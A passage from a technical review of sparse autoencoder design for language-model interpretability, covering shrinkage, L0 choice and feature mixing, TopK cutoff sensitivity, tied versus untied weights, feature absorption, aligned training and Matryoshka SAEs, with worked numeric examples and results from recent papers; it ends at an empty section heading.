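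O'Neill and colleagues trace this effect, called shrinkage, to Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties and credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with identifying it in SAEs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives Wright and Sharkey's formula as g − cd/2, where g is the true strength, c is the L1 coefficient and d is the dimension of the activation. Averaging the squared error over the d coordinates instead of summing it introduces the extra d, because it makes the penalty d times heavier relative to the error.

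The same paper proposes freezing the encoder after training, then retraining the decoder, along with a scaling factor for the latents, without any penalty. This can only partly correct shrinkage, because shrinkage subtracts a constant and scaling multiplies. If the constant is 0.5, a latent that should read 2.0 on one input and 0.9 on another reads 1.5 and 0.4, so it needs a factor of 1.33 for the first input and 2.25 for the second. No factor can restore a feature that has shrunk to zero. Gated SAEs address shrinkage during training. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) argues that the penalty is necessary for detecting which features are present but harmful for estimating their strength, so the design limits the penalty's influence, as far as possible, to the parameters that detect features.

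TopK needs no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tests whether this prevents shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then adjusting only the latents' values to minimize reconstruction error. In ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the values tended to rise. In TopK SAEs, the adjustments were smaller and had no consistent direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test. In its L1 SAE, the adjustment closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the values by nearly a quarter on average, while the average in its TopK SAE did not change. Because the active set stays fixed, the test measures shrinkage only in features that survived the penalty and misses those the penalty eliminated.

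### What happens when L0 is wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained far from it learns the wrong features. By contrast, researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat the choice of L0 as a preference between simpler codes (lower L0) and better reconstruction (higher L0).

Their smallest example has two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and the remaining inputs are empty. The SAE has one latent for each feature but may use only one latent at a time. On inputs with both features, it reconstructs feature 1 and misses feature 2, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent instead mixes features 1 and 2 in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, it reconstructs feature 1 alone somewhat worse but the pair much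 better, and the average error falls to 0.15. A dictionary with one latent for feature 1 and one for the combination is even less faithful to the true features, but its error is zero. In the same way, a "red triangle" latent could replace separate latents for color and shape.

The pressure to mix features also exists when there are more than two. Suppose the latent for feature A takes on a small share ε of feature B, and the limit on active latents sometimes cuts off B. On inputs where both features occur and B is cut off, the error falls in proportion to ε. On other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. Some mixing therefore lowers the total error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for perpendicular features and TopK SAEs with tied weights and no biases.

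They also trained BatchTopK SAEs on five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. When the SAE started from this correct solution and was trained at an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on some of the correlated feature. With a negative correlation, they took on a negative amount of it, and without correlation, the latents did not mix features.

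The proof does not fully explain this pattern, because without biases training favors positive mixing for any features that occur together. Biases probably account for the difference. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents only have to predict whether that feature is more or less likely than usual. If so, negative mixing should be common in language models, since most topics make most other topics less likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering a model by changing one latent often gives disappointing results.

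In a larger test with 50 correlated features, an average of 11 were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected, especially those for the most frequent features. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. At every L0 below 11, a researcher relying on a plot of sparsity against reconstruction would reject the correct dictionary.

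The damage was also hard to undo. Many latents were still wrong at the end of training when L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to 11, but the SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11. Researchers who don't know the right L0 therefore have reason to start high and lower it.

### Choosing L0 without knowing the features

Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns. If two otherwise perpendicular columns each contain a share γ of the same third feature, their cosine similarity is γ². For γ = 0.3 that is 0.09, which is small for one pair but noticeable in the average when mixing affects most columns. In the 50-feature test, the average was lowest at the true L0.

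They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing on more than 100 tasks also worked best at an L0 near 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing SAE latents, had an L0 below 100.

The agreement with sparse probing is important because the similarity measure assumes that overlap between columns is a sign of mixing, but a network may give related concepts such as "dog" and "cat" overlapping directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise a different concern. Some of the curves have a long, flat bottom, so the measure is better at showing that L0 is too low than at finding the best value. They recommend combining it with tests such as sparse probing where labels exist. A procedure that adjusts L0 automatically during training worked well on synthetic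 data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's dictionary size. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, the best L0 dropped from 11 to about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. Even then, the latents contained traces of the features left out, which is the hedging caused by too small a dictionary. So an L0 of 200 for Gemma-2-2B depends on the dictionary size as well as the model, and is not the number of concepts the model uses at once.

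Even within one dictionary, a single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B seemed to separate features better than at 200, while others seemed to mix them more. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK at such high L0s, perhaps because each latent can learn its own threshold. On the synthetic data, JumpReLU also settled close to the true L0 over a wide range of penalty weights. The version used has a penalty that levels off as a latent's activation grows, so it penalizes the number of active latents more than their strength and puts little pressure on strong latents to shrink.

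### When an exact count helps

An SAE with the correct L0 can still fail to recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created a harder problem by drawing 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each synthetic activation was the sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct average L0 (20).

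| SAE | Features recovered, equal firing rates | Features recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the first version of the test, every feature was equally common. TopK found nearly all of the 3,200 features, but only 3 had a close match in the BatchTopK dictionary, meaning a decoder column with cosine similarity above 0.8. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, which might seem reasonable on a real model.

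Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter constraint, which allows fewer alternative solutions. BatchTopK can use many latents on one input and few on another, so training can reach wrong dictionaries that TopK rules out. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not separate the constraint's effect from other differences in training.

If this is right, a strict assumption can help even when it is only roughly true. Each feature occurred independently, so the number of features per input had a standard deviation of about 4.5, and most inputs contained between 11 and 29. BatchTopK's assumption of 20 features on average was correct, but TopK's assumption of exactly 20 was wrong for most inputs. More than four in ten inputs had over 20 active features, and in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof this condition creates pressure to mix features. The proof does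 not strictly apply here because the features overlap, but any mixing was too slight to stop TopK from recovering them.

The second version had long-tailed firing rates, which are more like those of real SAE latents. The most common features appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, and the features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent. TopK still recovered far more features than the other designs, but it missed more than half of them. Missing a rare feature adds very little to an SAE's total error.

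Korznikov and colleagues got less clear results on SynthSAEBench, another synthetic dataset, which has correlated and hierarchical features, an average of 34 of them active at once. With k = 20, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. With k = 100, all four scores rose, and TopK reached 0.83. Since 20 is below the true average and 100 is above it, these results fit the claim that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

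The Matryoshka result conflicts with the benchmark's original experiments, where Matryoshka SAEs did best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45 in those experiments and did not train plain TopK. The two teams used different training settings and metrics, so it is hard to tell which result should carry over to other data.

It is also unclear whether TopK is better on language models. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with partly random weights stayed competitive with fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B, and they conclude that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simplified synthetic data. That conclusion may be too strong, because tests that barely distinguish trained SAEs from partly random ones might also miss a real difference in how many features SAEs recover.

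### Latents near the cutoff

A TopK latent can become inactive because other latents have become slightly stronger, even if its own value has not changed. In the opening example with k = 2, the second latent stays active at 0.9 only if at most one other latent exceeds it. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how often paraphrasing a text deactivates latents in this way. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active on a paraphrase of a text that activated it.

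One study trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using three widths from 3,072 to 12,288 latents. For rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Changing the width changed sensitivity by only about 0.02. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would have favored the setting with the lowest sensitivity.

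Latents become less stable when more of them can be active. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the gap in pre-activation between the last latent selected and the first one rejected, which shrinks as k grows because pre-activations are closer together further down the ranking. The gap was below 0.01 on 10% of examples at k = 32 and on 54% at k = 128. A latent's distance from the cutoff also predicted whether it would drop out after paraphrasing. Among the eighth of active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the eighth farthest away.

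Some of the decline probably reflects which activations the test counts. A larger k includes weaker activations that a smaller k would have left out for both the original and the paraphrase. These are the least stable, so they lower the average even if the strong latents are as reliable as before. The test also averages the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying an SAE trained on single tokens. An average is likely to contain more features than a single token does, each weaker, which could put even more latents near the cutoff. Some latents may also respond to particular words, in which case they should stop activating when the wording changes.

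Having a cutoff is part of the reason latents drop out when text is paraphrased. In a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, paraphrasing turned off 62% of the active latents closest to their thresholds, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. JumpReLU's thresholds stay fixed, however, while TopK's cutoff changes with the activations of competing latents.

The obvious remedy, training the SAE to widen the gap at the cutoff on every input, worked badly. It quadrupled the reconstruction error, left about a quarter of the latents unused and made rare latents less stable. Huang and colleagues instead added a loss that depends on the order of the latents:

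ranking loss = λ · average of max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

Here x′ is the paraphrase, aᵢ(x′) is the pre-activation of a latent that was active on the original text, and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the eight pre-activations just below the cutoff. The loss is zero if aᵢ(x′) exceeds B(x′) by at least γ (0.01 in the paper). Otherwise, training raises aᵢ(x′) or lowers the competing pre-activations.

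The sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555 on 856 texts that were not used to choose the method. Reconstruction error rose by about 1%, and the share of latents in use hardly changed. The benefit mostly disappeared on other models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 0.93, and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

Much of the gain on GPT-2 seems to have little to do with meaning. Huang and colleagues also measured how often rare latents active on one text were active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. The new loss raised this rate from 0.45 to 0.51, and it raised the rate for true paraphrases from 0.69 to 0.76. The difference between the two rates barely changed, so the repaired latents were active more often but were hardly better at distinguishing a paraphrase from an unrelated text.

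These results also complicate the advice to raise L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judge an SAE by whether its decoder directions match single features, while Huang and colleagues judge it by whether the same latents fire when the wording changes. A larger k could improve the directions but make the weakest activations less reliable. Nobody has measured both on the same SAEs, but a researcher who raises L0 to get cleaner features would have reason to trust a latent less when it barely makes the cutoff.

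## Tying or separating the encoder and decoder weights

In a tied SAE, each latent's encoder row and decoder column are the same vector. Early SAEs for language models were often tied. Researchers at Anthropic dropped the constraint in 2023, and separate weights soon became standard. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, uses Anthropic's untied design as its baseline.

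Tied weights still appear in theoretical work. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, use them in an SAE that adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often the latent fires. They prove that under certain conditions this method recovers every feature in data drawn from their statistical model.

### Detecting a feature and writing it

If a network's features are perpendicular, the best detector for a feature is the feature's own direction, because adding any other direction would make the detector respond to other features. The encoder and decoder should then use the same direction for each feature, and tying their weights reduces the ways training can fail. However, features in superposition overlap, so a detector that points along one feature also responds to others.

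For example, suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A tied latent for feature 1 has the encoder row (1, 0), so its encoder output is 0.6 when only feature 2 is present. A bias of −0.6 would reduce this to 0, but it would also subtract 0.6 from the output whenever feature 1 is present. An untied latent can instead use the encoder row (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Its decoder column can still be (1, 0), in which case the cosine similarity between the row and the column is 0.8.

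According to Anthropic's researchers, the encoder and decoder directions in their SAEs differed because offsetting the encoder rows of similar features from their decoder columns reduced crosstalk. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work, found a median cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions and took this as evidence against tying. But a mismatch supports untying only if it helps the SAE represent the right features, and it can also come from an error.

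### How absorption lowers the penalty

Suppose that feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". Feature 1 is the parent and feature 2 the child, and the parent can also occur alone. Their directions f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular and have length one. Two dictionaries reconstruct this data perfectly:

| Dictionary | Parent latent | Child latent | L1 penalty when both features occur |
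|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Reads f₁, writes f₁ | Reads f₂, writes f₂ | 2 |
| Absorbed | Reads f₁ − f₂, writes f₁ | Reads √2·f₂, writes (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 1.41 |

When the parent occurs alone, only the parent latent fires in both dictionaries, at strength 1. When both features occur, the absorbed dictionary's parent latent has activation 1 − 1 = 0, and the child latent fires at √2 and reconstructs f₁ + f₂ by itself. Only one latent is active, and the penalty is lower than in the other dictionary. Someone inspecting the parent latent would still label it "animal", because it fires on animals and its decoder direction is "animal", but it doesn't fire on dogs.

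Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this error and proved that the L1 penalty favors it. Their proof considers dictionaries in which the child latent has taken over a share δ of the parent, and the parent's encoder row is f₁ − δf₂. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the penalty falls as δ rises from 0 to 1, so even a very small penalty weight λ pushes training toward absorption. The proof lets the child's decoder column grow longer, which reduces the penalty on inputs with both features from 2 to 1. If all columns have length one, the penalty on these inputs is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ rises, reaching 1.41 at δ = 1.

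*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word for the opposite case, where one latent for a family such as fruit replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. This hurts reconstruction, so it lowers the total training loss only when the sparsity coefficient λ is above a threshold. For k active children, each with an individual part of size α, the paper puts that threshold at λ = α²k/(k − 1), where the added error, kα², equals the reduction in the sparsity penalty from having k − 1 fewer active latents. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the decoder directions of parents and children followed the ordering that the formula predicts.

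Tying rules out the absorbed dictionary in the table. The parent latent has to write f₁ to reconstruct the parent when it occurs alone, so with tied weights it must also read f₁. Its dot product with the input is then 1 whether or not the child is present, so no bias or threshold can separate the two cases. If the child latent still wrote f₁ + f₂, the reconstruction would contain f₁ twice when the child is present.

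This argument applies to SAEs in which whether a latent fires depends only on its own reading, such as ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. In a TopK SAE, the parent latent can also be switched off because other latents have higher readings. For example, two tied latents with the columns f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 have readings of 1 and 0.71 when the parent feature occurs alone, and 1 and 1.41 when both features occur. With k = 1, only the first latent fires when the parent occurs alone, only the second fires when both features occur, and both reconstructions are perfect. With k = 2, both latents fire in both cases and the reconstructions are wrong. Tying therefore protects a TopK SAE from this kind of absorption only if k is high enough, which is another reason to avoid setting L0 too low.

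### The "starts with S" latent

Chanin and colleagues found absorption while testing whether SAEs learn the first letters of words. They used prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", which Gemma-2-2B should complete with "D". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and compared it with the most similar latent in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. No SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to catch most of the words but also fired on many wrong ones.

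In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on the token "short", although a "starts with S" probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responded to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually did, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

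Two interventions showed that the model was using this contribution, whereas the probe alone would have shown only that the information was present. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's answer for "short" far more than removing any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder column before setting the latent to zero.

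To measure how common this is, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the SAE's latents for that letter activated. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than any other. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained with L1 penalties or TopK on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. This fits the explanation above, since a wider dictionary has room for more latents about single words, and a stricter sparsity limit increases the training pressure to turn off the general ones.

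The measured rates are probably too low because they leave out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, or where the main latent fires weakly rather than not at all. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has already copied the first letter to the end of the prompt and changes at the original word have little effect. First letters are an unusually clean test because every word has a known answer, whereas nobody has a complete list of the cases on which a latent for a concept such as deception should fire.

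### Tied SAEs on data with known features

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy dataset with four perpendicular features and an untied SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed dictionary for that pair and still recovered the other two.

The absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied slightly. With both features at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22. With the parent at 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. The child latent can only output the two features in a fixed proportion, so the parent latent fires weakly to correct the proportion. Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

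When follow-up experiments tied the weights, the SAE recovered the correct features in the original hierarchical dataset. It also recovered ten features represented in nine dimensions, where each overlapped slightly with the others. Reconstruction was no longer perfect there, because a tied encoder cannot cancel the overlap.

Tying also helped when the SAE had spare latents. With eight latents for four independent features, an untied SAE learned one feature twice and used another latent for a combination of two features. A tied SAE learned one latent per feature and left the other four unused. It still found the correct features when one of them was the parent of two others.

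The advantage disappeared when the dictionary was too small. The next dataset had 20 perpendicular features with different strengths and frequencies, and the SAE had five latents. When the features were independent, both kinds of SAE learned the five that contributed most to the squared error. The experimenters then made two of those five, A and B, always occur together with a parent P that was not among the five. This caused hedging in the tied SAE, where the latent for A now contained some of P and a small negative amount of B, and the latent for B contained some of P and a negative amount of A. When P was itself one of the five, the SAE spread A, B and P over two latents and used the freed latent for a different feature.

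All of the mixed latents were still perpendicular to one another, which the negative amounts make possible. If the two columns are proportional to A + aP − bB and B + aP − bA, their inner product is a² − 2b, which is zero when b = a²/2. With a = 0.4, for example, subtracting 0.08 of the other feature is enough. Adding a penalty for overlapping columns would therefore not fix these latents, and a researcher who checked only for overlap would find nothing wrong.

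The mixing was visible in the latents' activations. The latent for A fired strongly when A was present and weakly when P occurred without it, so a histogram of its activations had several peaks. Adding a loss term that discouraged the weak activations removed the mixing in the toy data, though in one case the SAE then had no latent for the parent. The experimenters could not get the method to work well on language models, where the peaks may overlap.

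They also trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and still found patterns that resembled absorption. They explain this by arguing that these dictionaries were almost certainly too small as well. If so, tying may have replaced absorption with another kind of mixing. They did not identify which features the latents had mixed, so this remains a guess.

### What tying assumes about overlap

Tying itself produces the perpendicular columns in these experiments. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) derives the effect for tied SAEs with unit-length columns and no biases. Suppose two latents fire together at strengths z₁ and z₂, and their columns have an inner product of ρ. If these strengths give the best possible reconstruction, the first latent's encoder outputs z₁ + ρz₂. But this output is also the latent's strength, z₁, so ρz₂ must be zero. Training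 therefore pushes the columns of latents that fire together toward right angles, while those of latents that never fire together can overlap by any amount.

This kind of tied SAE assumes that features that occur together have perpendicular directions. The toy features met this assumption exactly or nearly, which made the tests favorable to tying. If a network gives "dog" and "pet" overlapping directions and often activates both, a tied SAE has to distort at least one direction or accept errors in the features' strengths. A bias helps by subtracting the average crosstalk, but it subtracts the same amount on every input.

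Costa and Tolooshams trained tied and untied versions of four designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and about 40 active at a time. In the tied SAEs without biases, latents that often fired strongly together had columns that were nearly perpendicular or slightly opposed, but overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training. In the untied SAEs, many pairs that fired together had overlapping columns, yet each latent's encoder row barely responded to the other's column. The same happens in the earlier example, where the row (1, −0.75) does not respond to feature 2.

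But absorption produces the same pattern. In the absorbed dictionary, the columns of the parent and child latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and the parent's encoder row, f₁ − f₂, does not respond to the child's column. The same is true at every intermediate stage, when both latents are active together. Algebraically, absorption is interference cancellation between the directions f₁ and f₁ + f₂. Whether it is an error depends on whether the network's own features are "animal" and "dog" or "animal" and "dog including animal", which cannot be determined from the SAE's weights. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that their measure cannot identify absorption without other evidence.

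### Reading the gap between encoder and decoder

The same ambiguity affects a simpler measurement, the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder row and its decoder column. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed it for two public collections of SAEs. For Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in some early ones. For Llama Scope on Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below Gemma's at every depth. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity near zero, so the encoder and decoder directions are clearly aligned to some extent.

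Either explanation could account for an average cosine similarity of 0.8. If a latent must not respond to one other feature that overlaps with its own by ρ, its encoder row and decoder column have a cosine similarity of √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.8 for an overlap of 0.6. In the fully absorbed dictionary, the similarity is 0.71 for both the parent and the child. Many small overlaps could also combine to lower the similarity to 0.8.

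The evidence in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looks more specific. The average similarity between its SAE's encoder and decoder directions was 0.57, and it was lower for latents whose directions overlapped more with another latent's. The paper concludes that the encoder is reducing interference and that untied weights are important. But absorption would produce the same correlation, because it also makes a child latent's column overlap with its parent's.

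*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that the mismatch is natural and necessary because sparsity determines encoder directions more than meaning does. Part of its evidence is that encoder rows are nearly perpendicular to the average activation. This is weak support, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Its practical advice, to look for redundant latents by comparing decoder columns, is easier to defend. The absorbed parent and child have overlapping decoder columns, but their encoder rows have a cosine similarity of −0.71, so comparing encoder rows would make them look like opposites.

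Liu and Deng treat the encoder direction as evidence about what activates a latent and the decoder direction as evidence about what the latent does. In Llama-3.1-8B, encoder rows matched coherent groups of input tokens mostly in the early layers, while decoder columns matched coherent groups of output tokens mostly in the late layers. This model uses different vectors for a token as input and as output, so the two comparisons would give different results even for a tied SAE. The results therefore do not show that each latent reads one concept and writes another.

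Researchers have to look at the inputs to tell absorption from useful interference cancellation. They can find suspicious cases quickly by listing the passages that align with a latent's decoder column but do not activate the latent. For the "starts with S" latent, "short" should be on the list. The list would also contain passages where the latent correctly stays inactive despite an overlapping feature, so a person or a labeled probe still has to judge whether the concept is present. Researchers made that judgment for one family of concepts in the first-letter experiments and found real absorption, but the results don't show how much of the average gap it explains.

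### Aligned training

Some recent methods connect the encoder and decoder directions without making them equal. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) starts training with tied weights and then lets them separate. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder column to equal 1 throughout training.

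The number 1 comes from a simple consistency condition. If a latent fires at strength z and writes z·d, where d is its decoder column, then its encoder row w should read z from that output. Ignoring biases, this means that w · d = 1. To enforce it, training adjusts a free vector a and computes the encoder row as

w = a + [(1 − a · d)/‖d‖²] d

If d is (1, 0) and a is (0.3, −0.75), the formula adds 0.7 of d and gives w = (1, −0.75), the row that did not respond to feature 2 in the first example. Full tying would require w to be (1, 0). Aligned training therefore fixes how a latent responds to its own column but still lets it cancel interference from other columns.

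Brzozowski and Chung chose this constraint after looking at existing SAEs, where the inner products clustered near 0 and near 1. Higher values correlated with having a close match in a second SAE (0.65) and, more weakly, with better automated interpretability scores (0.32). Some of the latents near 0 may have received little training, since a latent that never fires gets no signal to align its encoder and decoder directions. The correlations therefore don't establish that raising the inner product makes a latent more interpretable.

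The training results are more direct evidence. Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. With ReLU, aligned SAEs reconstructed activations better than standard ones at the same L0 for both models and all dictionary sizes. With TopK and BatchTopK, they did better only at some sparsity levels. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of the latents were dead (never fired), and aligned training reduced this to almost none. Aligned training also made dictionaries from different random seeds more similar.

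In a separate comparison with 16,384 latents on the same two models, full tying reduced the number of dead latents but gave worse reconstructions than standard SAEs, while aligned training improved on standard SAEs in both respects. This suggests that letting the encoder point away from the decoder helps reconstruction, but that standard training allows more freedom than necessary. Better reconstruction could still come from cancelling interference or from absorption, since both make codes more efficient.

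Only spurious correlation removal tested how well the latents separated concepts, and it used SAEs with 65,000 latents. Aligned SAEs did better on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, standard SAEs were slightly ahead up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned SAEs led by a growing margin above that. Brzozowski and Chung interpret this to mean that alignment helps more when an SAE must be more selective, but a higher L0 makes an SAE less selective. The result is still encouraging for anyone who follows Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's advice to train SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 near 200.

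Aligned training does not prevent absorption. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent latent has encoder vector f₁ − f₂ and decoder vector f₁, and the child latent has encoder vector √2·f₂ and decoder vector (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each pair has an inner product of 1, so both latents satisfy the constraint exactly. The L1 penalty favors them as much as it does in an ordinary untied SAE.

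## Nested dictionaries and the assumption of hierarchy

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption through the training loss and leave the weights untied. The first latents in the dictionary must work as a small SAE on their own, a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full width. This design assumes that a network's features range from general to specific, and that a small dictionary will learn the general ones if it has to reconstruct every input by itself.

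### A loss for every prefix

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up one reconstruction error for each size m in a list M:

loss = sum over m in M of ‖x − x̂_m‖²

x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the decoder bias. If training uses an L1 penalty, each size has its own term. Their largest SAE used the sizes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, so the first 2,048 latents affect all five errors and the last 34,816 affect only one. An early latent therefore lowers the loss most if it is useful on many inputs, so training favors common, general concepts in the early latents.

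The loss also makes absorption expensive. Suppose "animal" occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with "dog" on another 10%, and the two directions are perpendicular and have length one. In the absorbed dictionary from the previous section, the "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs, which lowers the L1 penalty on them from 2λ to 1.41λ, where λ is the penalty weight. Now add a prefix that contains only the "animal" latent. On a dog, the correct latent writes "animal" and misses "dog", for an error of 1. The absorbed latent writes nothing, for an error of 2. The total loss on a dog over both sizes is

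correct dictionary: 1 + 3λ

absorbed dictionary: 2 + 1.41λ

Full absorption now lowers the loss only if λ is above about 0.63. A little absorption should still remain, because reducing the "animal" latent's activation on dogs by a small amount δ raises the prefix error by δ² but lowers the penalties by about 2λδ.

Bussmann and colleagues found roughly this on synthetic data in which each child feature could occur only with its parent. An ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when a child was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing, and its decoder columns matched the true features with only slight mixing. In a small language model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents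 for "Lily" and "Sue" and also kept a general one that fired on both.

The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and about 65,000 latents:

| At an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Reducing absorption is expected to worsen reconstruction somewhat, because absorption uses a limited number of active latents efficiently. At higher L0s, the language model predicted text about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from the others. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka latents capture more of what the model uses. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

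### How the advantage depends on width and sparsity

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that at L0s between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

As the other designs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, their reconstructions and automated interpretability scores generally improved, but absorption got worse and most became worse at removing spurious correlations. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved at removing spurious correlations, and their absorption rose only slightly. The other designs' decline at removing spurious correlations persisted when Karvonen and colleagues deleted more latents, which they tried because the test's fixed number is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. The difference between the designs matters to anyone looking for rare concepts,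 who needs a wide dictionary but doesn't want to lose the general latents.

Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs above an L0 of 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found evidence that the best L0 for Gemma-2-2B is near 200, so nesting may partly compensate for setting L0 too low. The improvement in spurious correlation removal also did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but the evidence for nesting still comes largely from one language model.

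Nested training has become part of widely used public tools. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3 are JumpReLU SAEs trained with an additional Matryoshka loss. Anyone who studies Gemma 3 with these SAEs adopts the assumption of hierarchy, even if their research question is unrelated to it.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

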